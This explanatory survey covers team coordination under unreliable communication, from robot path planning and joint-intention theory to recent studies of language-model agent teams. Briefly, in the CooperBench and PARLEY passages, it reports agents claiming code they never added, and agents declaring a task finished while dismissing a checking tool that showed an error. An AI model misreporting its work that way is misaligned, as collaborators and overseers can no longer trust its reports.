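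If each robot plans for the team from its own copy of the belief, the two robots may now calculate different joint plans. They won't drive into an obstacle, because each sees a blocked cell before entering it. But they may collide with each other, because a joint plan guarantees no collisions only if both robots follow it, and robot 1 may not be where robot 2's plan puts it. A central planner would still produce one plan, but that plan might send a robot to a cell already known to be blocked.

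Parimi and colleagues did not test MAGIC with lost messages, so nobody has measured how quickly its advantage would disappear. *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication* (2026) gives some idea of what to expect by analysing a team that temporarily loses contact. Each agent keeps updating its own belief, and the longer the blackout lasts, the more the beliefs can differ. Better sensors make them diverge faster, because each agent learns more per step that the others don't. The agents can calculate the rate of divergence during the blackout from the properties of their sensors alone. When they meet again, they merge their beliefs about each cell, giving more weight to agents that have visited it more often since the last merge.

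*MEF-Explore* (2025) tests exploration with no communication, so the robots share neither maps nor positions. The experimenters can combine the robots' maps afterwards to measure the team's coverage, but no robot can use the combined map while exploring.

A change in the building can also cut the network. In *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025), a robot goes to a distant goal while its teammates form a chain of relays back to a base station. A closing door or a new obstacle can split this chain into groups that can't communicate with one another. No central planner can then reach every robot, so each group has to look for positions that restore the chain and still let the robots complete the task.

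Planning for silence from the start is safer than losing messages unexpectedly. In Shofer and colleagues' work, agents that never communicate may take longer routes, but their plans can't conflict. Robot B waits to hear from A and takes silence to mean that the way is through R, so it depends on the radio even when it hears nothing. If A is on L and its message gets lost, B sets off in the wrong direction, and on one-way edges it could never come back.

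## Restoring common knowledge by communicating

Reliable communication is of little use to a team whose members don't know when to communicate. Suppose robot A finds that the only door to the goal has closed permanently, and gives up without telling robot B. B may wait for A indefinitely, or finish its own half of a job that can no longer succeed. At the start it was common knowledge that both robots wanted to reach the goal, but it stopped being so when A gave up.

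### The duty to tell the others

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, illustrate the problem with an example of two drivers. B does not know his way home, so A leads and B follows until B recognises the route. Suppose each driver intends to do his part as long as the other does, and this is common belief between them (usually called "mutual belief" in work on teams). The convoy can still break up, because nothing obliges a driver who changes his mind to tell the other.

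| What happens | With separate intentions | With a joint commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A realises that he doesn't know where B lives | A may speed away, leaving B puzzled | A has to tell B |
| B recognises the way home | B may pull over to enjoy the view | B has to signal to A |
| B pulls over with engine trouble | A may think that B now knows the way, and drive on | Without a signal, A assumes that B still needs him |
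| A makes an unexpected turn | B may think that A is lost, and make other plans | B keeps following until A says otherwise |

In the last two rows, the convoy breaks up even though neither driver has given up. A may be ready to stop whenever B does, but if B does not know this, B may keep driving a failing car for fear that A will misread the stop.

Treating the team as a single agent, which keeps its goal until it believes that the goal is reached or impossible, doesn't repair this. If A alone learns that he can't lead, he can no longer have the goal, while the team as a whole does not yet believe that anything is wrong. So the members can rely on one another only to either keep the goal or report why they haven't.

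Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, base their account of teams on this kind of commitment, the joint persistent goal. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, give the full definition. Let $p$ be the goal and $q$ the reason for pursuing it. An agent has a weak goal if one of these is true:

- It does not believe that $p$ is true yet, and wants it to become true.
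- It believes that $p$ is true, and wants this to become mutual belief.
- It believes that $p$ can never be true, and wants this to become mutual belief.
- It believes that $q$ no longer holds, and wants this to become mutual belief.

Write $M$ for "$x$ and $y$ mutually believe that", $G_x\,p$ for "$x$ wants $p$ to become true", $W_x$ for "$x$ has a weak goal" and $\Box\neg p$ for "$p$ will never be true". Then $x$ and $y$ have a joint persistent goal if

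$$M\neg p \;\wedge\; M(G_x\,p \wedge G_y\,p) \;\wedge\; \big[\,M(W_x \wedge W_y)\ \text{ until }\ Mp \,\vee\, M\Box\neg p \,\vee\, M\neg q\,\big].$$

At the start, both agents believe that the goal is still open and that both want it. From then on, each can count on the other to work towards the goal or to try to tell the team that it is reached, impossible or irrelevant. This commitment lasts until the team mutually believes the news. Nebel and colleagues' path-finding robots, for example, can carry out this duty by announcing success.

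Under this definition, an agent may not drop the goal merely because it suspects its partner has, so it might keep working on something its partner already knows is pointless. Levesque and colleagues accept this waste because the partner must end it by reporting what it knows, whereas a team whose members quit on suspicion would break up at the first misunderstanding.

Smith and Cohen show how ordinary messages create and end such a commitment. If $x$ asks $y$ to do something, $x$ takes on its side of the commitment at once, but $y$ is not committed until it accepts. If $y$ refuses, $x$ is released. After $y$ reports that the job is done and $x$ believes it, both can drop the goal of doing it, but they are still committed to establishing mutual belief that it is done. These results assume that agents are sincere and that messages arrive.

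### When a member drops out silently

Levesque and colleagues also assume that an agent can always turn its discovery into mutual belief. An agent often can't do this over a channel that may lose messages, and a robot that has broken down can't send messages at all.

Suppose B and C are carrying a heavy crate together while A waits out of sight to open a gate. C's battery dies without warning. C cannot report this, but B sees it happen, so B has the duty to tell A. If B says nothing, A waits at the gate forever. If B reports that the plan has become impossible, A is free to leave. The joint persistent goal determines when the team may stop, even with the crate undelivered, but not who could take C's place.

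Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans describes the plan itself in more detail. The members agree on a recipe, which divides the task into steps, and on who does each step. Each member intends to do their own steps and intends that the others' steps succeed. In the example, the recipe identifies the step that C has left undone, and A has a reason to help with it. The convoy example is partly a criticism of an earlier version by Grosz and Candace Sidner, which relied on individual intentions and mutual belief. Grosz and Kraus's version adds a commitment to the joint activity and covers agents who know only part of how to do their task.

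Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes STEAM, a program that uses joint intentions as its building blocks and borrows from SharedPlans. A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to carry out an action together, with the team mutually believing throughout that it is doing so. STEAM builds a hierarchy of these, with one for the whole activity and others for the steps that the entire team has to perform. When a step turns out to be unachievable, the team forms a new joint intention to replan. In the crate example, B would report the loss of C, the joint intention to deliver the crate would survive, and the team could agree that A will prop the gate open and come back to carry.

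None of this helps if nobody sees C fail. One remedy is to put a time limit in the reason $q$, as in "we are doing this until six o'clock". Levesque and colleagues mention such a time limit as a way out of disagreements. If everyone can see an accurate clock, the commitment ends at six for the whole team without anyone sending a message.

Regular signals can reveal the failure earlier. If each robot reports once a minute and the others treat three minutes of silence as a failure, A and B will notice that C has failed. If each report independently has a 10% chance of being lost, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that three given consecutive reports from a working robot will all be lost. When that happens, its teammates wrongly replace it.

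### When a message is worth its cost

Agents could avoid most misunderstandings by reporting everything, but messages take time and energy. An agent should send one if

$$V_{\text{send}} - V_{\text{silent}} > c,$$

where $V$ is the reward that the team can expect in each case and $c$ is the cost of the message.

Suppose the agents in the tiger problem have one step left, each has listened once, and sending a message carries a penalty of 5. If neither agent communicates, their best option is to listen again, for a reward of −2. If agent 1 reports that it heard the tiger on the left, they can open the right-hand door together, for an expected reward of 9.5 before the penalty. The report therefore raises their expected reward by 11.5, more than twice the penalty for sending it.

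Whether agent 2 should reply depends on what it heard. If it also heard the tiger on the left, both agents will open the right door anyway, so a reply gains nothing. If it heard the tiger on the right, the two sounds cancel out, and opening the right door would give an average reward of −15. A warning lets both agents listen instead, for a reward of −2, so it gains 13.

| What the agents send | Average reward | Messages on average | Reward after paying for messages |
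|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Agent 1's sound | 9.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Both sounds | 12.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Agent 1's sound, and agent 2's only if it differs | 12.8 | 1.26 | 6.5 |

Always replying loses more than it gains, but replying only when there is disagreement is the best of the four. The thresholds of Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman also determine when to communicate, but they are based on the probability of choosing the best action instead of a penalty for each message.

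These numbers hold only if the warning arrives. If it gets lost, agent 1 opens the right door while agent 2 listens, and the average reward is −46. After subtracting the communication cost, the warning is worth sending only if the chance of losing it is below 18%. If the chance is higher, agent 2 does better to ignore the sound it heard and open the right door with its teammate. The agents also need common knowledge that agent 1 reports first, since otherwise both may speak or both may wait.

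### What to put in the message

An agent can send what it observed, what it believes, what it intends to do or what it thinks the team should do. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) found that sending probabilities can lose essential information. For example, two agents might each see a different fair coin and have to say whether the coins match. Each agent puts the chance of a match at 50% whatever it sees, so they learn nothing by exchanging probabilities but can answer the question by exchanging observations.

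Announcing an intention has a different drawback, because it fixes the sender's action. If agent 1 in the tiger problem announces that it will open the right door, an agent 2 that heard the tiger on the right can do no better than open the same door, for an expected reward of −15. A suggestion leaves both agents free to change their minds. If they suggest different doors, they know they disagree and can listen instead, for a reward of −2.

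The method in *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, from December 2024, extracts information about observations from such suggestions. An agent uses it as follows:

1. It keeps a list of the beliefs that its teammate might have, starting from the team's common starting belief.
2. After each action, it extends the list to cover everything the teammate might have observed.
3. When the teammate suggests a joint action, it deletes every belief that would have led to a different suggestion.
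4. It combines its own belief with one that remains, and uses the result to choose a joint action.

Suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left. Agent 2 infers from agent 1's suggestion what agent 1 heard, then multiplies their two beliefs. Comparing $0.85 \cdot 0.85$ for left with $0.15 \cdot 0.15$ for right gives 97% for left. This is exact because the starting belief is even. Multiplying would count an uneven starting belief twice.

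The table gives the average total reward for teams of two, with later rewards counting for less. The fourth column lists the best published results, and the other columns are averages from 2,000 simulations. In the last column, each agent plans for the team using its own observations and ignores all messages.

| Problem | Share all observations | Suggest actions | One agent decides for both from its own observations | Best published policy without messages | Ignore messages |
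|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 59.5 | 58.5 | 34.3 | 13.5 | −68.1 |
| Two transmitters on one channel | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Two robots meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 5.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Mars rovers with a random starting state | 23.9 | 19.8 | 16.4 | none | 15.3 |

In the tiger problem, sharing suggestions worked almost as well as sharing full observations. On the shared channel and the small grid, messages barely helped, because a good joint policy prepared in advance did as well without them. The rovers' score dropped more when they sent only suggestions, since one suggestion can fit many beliefs. When the agents instead sent a label for the exact group of beliefs behind the suggestion, the score returned to 23.9, but this requires them to have identical copies of the policies. Even sending only suggestions requires the agents to share a starting belief and know how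 their teammates choose suggestions. It also assumes that sending messages carries no penalty and that messages never get lost.

### Language-model agents with different facts

Language-model agents can write to one another about anything in ordinary language, and their messages normally arrive, but their teams still often fail. Cemri and colleagues studied why in 2025, examining more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks for building such teams, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a breakdown for a set of just over 200 transcripts, in which specification problems accounted for 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents for 36.9% and poor checking of results for 21.3%.

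These categories do not show whether agents lacked information or misused it. Experiments can separate the two by changing what the agents have in common while keeping the task the same. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *TeamGym*, did this in October 2026 with problems from law, finance, medicine and software. They identified the smallest set of facts that settles each problem, such as the payments and rules needed to work out a payroll tax. They then compared three arrangements:

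- One model gets all the facts and decides alone.
- Each member of a team gets one fact, and a coordinator questions them one at a time before deciding.
- Each member gets a longer document that contains its fact, and has to find it.

Across eight models, the second arrangement succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than the first, and the third succeeded 19.9 points less often than the second. In the second, the team has every fact it needs and no irrelevant material, so the drop comes from how its members exchange and combine the facts. In the third, members can also fail individually, since they cannot pass on a fact they have overlooked.

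Longer messages helped up to a point. When Park and colleagues raised the length limit from 32 to 128 tokens (pieces of words), the success rate of GPT-5.5 rose from 55.3% to 78.6% on two sets of legal problems, but 256 tokens brought no further gain. Reading more messages can also lower the success rate. In one test on tax problems, some team members had documents but no relevant fact. The team succeeded 21.2% of the time when the final decision-maker read everyone's messages, and 68.9% when it read only those from members with a relevant fact.

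Psychologists have long known a human version of this problem. *Consilience* (2026) explains that groups spend more time discussing what everybody already knows than what only one member knows, and are less likely to find the right answer when the facts are spread among them. HiddenBench, a 2025 set of 65 tasks that divide the facts this way, reproduced many of these failures with language models.

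Knowing what a partner knows can help. *Beneath the Surface* (April 2026) describes a game in which players give one another clues. The experimenters gave two copies of a model the same stories and told each copy which other player knew them. Stronger models used this information to improve their clues, for example by making them less obvious to the two opponents, who did not know the stories.

### Details that nobody settles

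In a March 2026 experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, Chacón Sartori (2026, *The Specification Gap*) varied how much of the task description two agents had in common. Each agent wrote half of the functions in a program component, without exchanging messages. The functions had to use the same stored data, so they would fail if one agent stored it as a list and the other as a dictionary. To provoke this clash, Chacón Sartori told one agent to prefer lists and the other to prefer dictionaries.

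With a full description of every function, the combined program passed 58.2% of its tests. With only the functions' names and inputs, it passed 24.6%. A single agent that wrote everything passed 88.6% and 55.8%. The single agent had another advantage, because it could see the starting code that sets up the data. A second experiment separated the two effects:

| Average share of tests passed | Starting code visible | Starting code hidden |
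|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the code lowered performance by 11 to 15 points, and splitting the work lowered it by 16 to 20. A gap remained even when both agents had read the code that should have resolved their conflict. The opposite instructions must explain some of this gap, since agents without such preferences would clash less often. Still, shared knowledge of the starting code was not enough to prevent clashes when each agent had a private reason to depart from it.

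Restoring the full description recovered the lost performance. Chacón Sartori asked another agent to combine the two halves, which had been written from the bare description. The agent passed 88.9% of the tests when it had the full description and 52.7% when it did not. A list of the conflicts between the halves did not help, probably because it showed where the agents disagreed but not which of them was right.

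Agents that can communicate may still leave a necessary detail unsettled. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) gave eight Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents one step each of an eight-step calculation. The result depended on whether they rounded after each step or only at the end, but no single agent was responsible for that choice. The agents discussed rounding in all ten runs, never agreed on it, and failed every time. In the study's other tasks, making one agent the coordinator did not reliably improve results.

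Giving a team a plan that someone else has written may not be enough either. *AgentWorld* (September 2026) compared teams that could not communicate, with and without a commonly known, human-written plan. The plan did not help. Teams that had it succeeded slightly less often, but the test covered only 35 tasks, so the small drop means little. The plan may have failed to help because agents who cannot report what happens cannot adjust it together.

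### Promises and expectations

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) is a set of 652 programming tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same software. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. Each agent works on its own copy, and the researchers merge the results at the end. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

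The agents could message each other at any time and spent up to 20% of their steps doing so. Compared with pairs that had no messages, this did not significantly raise their success rate, but it did reduce conflicting edits. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs ended with conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The agents used messages well to settle who would edit which lines, but often did not discuss what the new code should do.

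Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent announced its changes, but the other worked as if they didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent broke a promise, or gave its partner no way to check that it had kept it |
| Communication | 26% | The agents didn't share their intentions, or left questions unanswered |

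Only the last row clearly describes a lack of shared knowledge. In the first row, the information arrived but the receiver did not use it. In the second, an agent might claim to have added code that was missing after the merge, leaving its partner to build on a false belief it could not check. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should send evidence with their promises, such as the exact first line of a new function.

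Agents may also disregard evidence that they both have. *PARLEY* (November 2026) describes two agents whose task was to make their grids match. A checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared the grids identical and blamed the tool. They held a false mutual belief that they had finished.

### Seeing one another's progress

Some newer systems rely less on messages and let agents read a common record. In one experiment in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, November 2026), two of four agents each held a different half of a calculation. Their instructions mentioned no other agents and presented a storage space as each agent's own. When all four used the same space, both agents found the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a separately built copy of the experiment. They never found it when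 each agent had a private space.

This worked without common knowledge of the channel, or even of the team, because each agent needed only a number that another agent had left. It would not help generals who must each be sure that the others will attack before attacking themselves.

A common record can also reduce messaging. In the study by Destefanis and Aste, eight agents produced about 42% less text with shared files on a task where each agent knew a different part of the specification. Requiring more files only added work on a task that agents already passed from one to the next through files.

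Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, built a system in which this record also covers the state of the work. Agents post each finding as soon as it is usable, and each approach that has failed. They claim tasks from a common list that shows who is doing what. An agent that finds a fault in a teammate's result adds a warning to the record, and every agent must deal with the open warnings that affect it before it finishes. This resembles the duty to report that a goal is impossible, except that the agents report to a record they all read instead of to one another.

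Mao and colleagues published the system in June 2026 and later tested it with newer models on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Two GPT-6 Astra agents scored 85.0%, against 71.7% for one agent in OpenAI's Codex. Two Claude Opus 5.5 agents scored 93.3%, against 81.7% for one agent in Claude Code, and took half the time. Teams in which helpers reported only to a main agent did no better than a single agent and cost more, partly because the helpers repeated one another's work.

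This apparent reversal of *CooperBench*'s result within a year may partly reflect differences between the tests. Mao and colleagues used much stronger models and only ten tasks, and each of their agents submitted a complete solution instead of half of a merged one. Their comparison of versions of their own system is more informative. When they removed any one of its coordination methods, two agents were only about as fast as one.

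The system also tracks whether each agent is still running, so a failed agent doesn't have to announce its own failure. If an agent stops before finishing a task, a teammate that needs the result builds it, reusing whatever the first agent had already posted. With four agents instead of two, the team was faster, but its accuracy fell by three to four points because agents relied on each other's work and one faulty result in the record could end up in several solutions.
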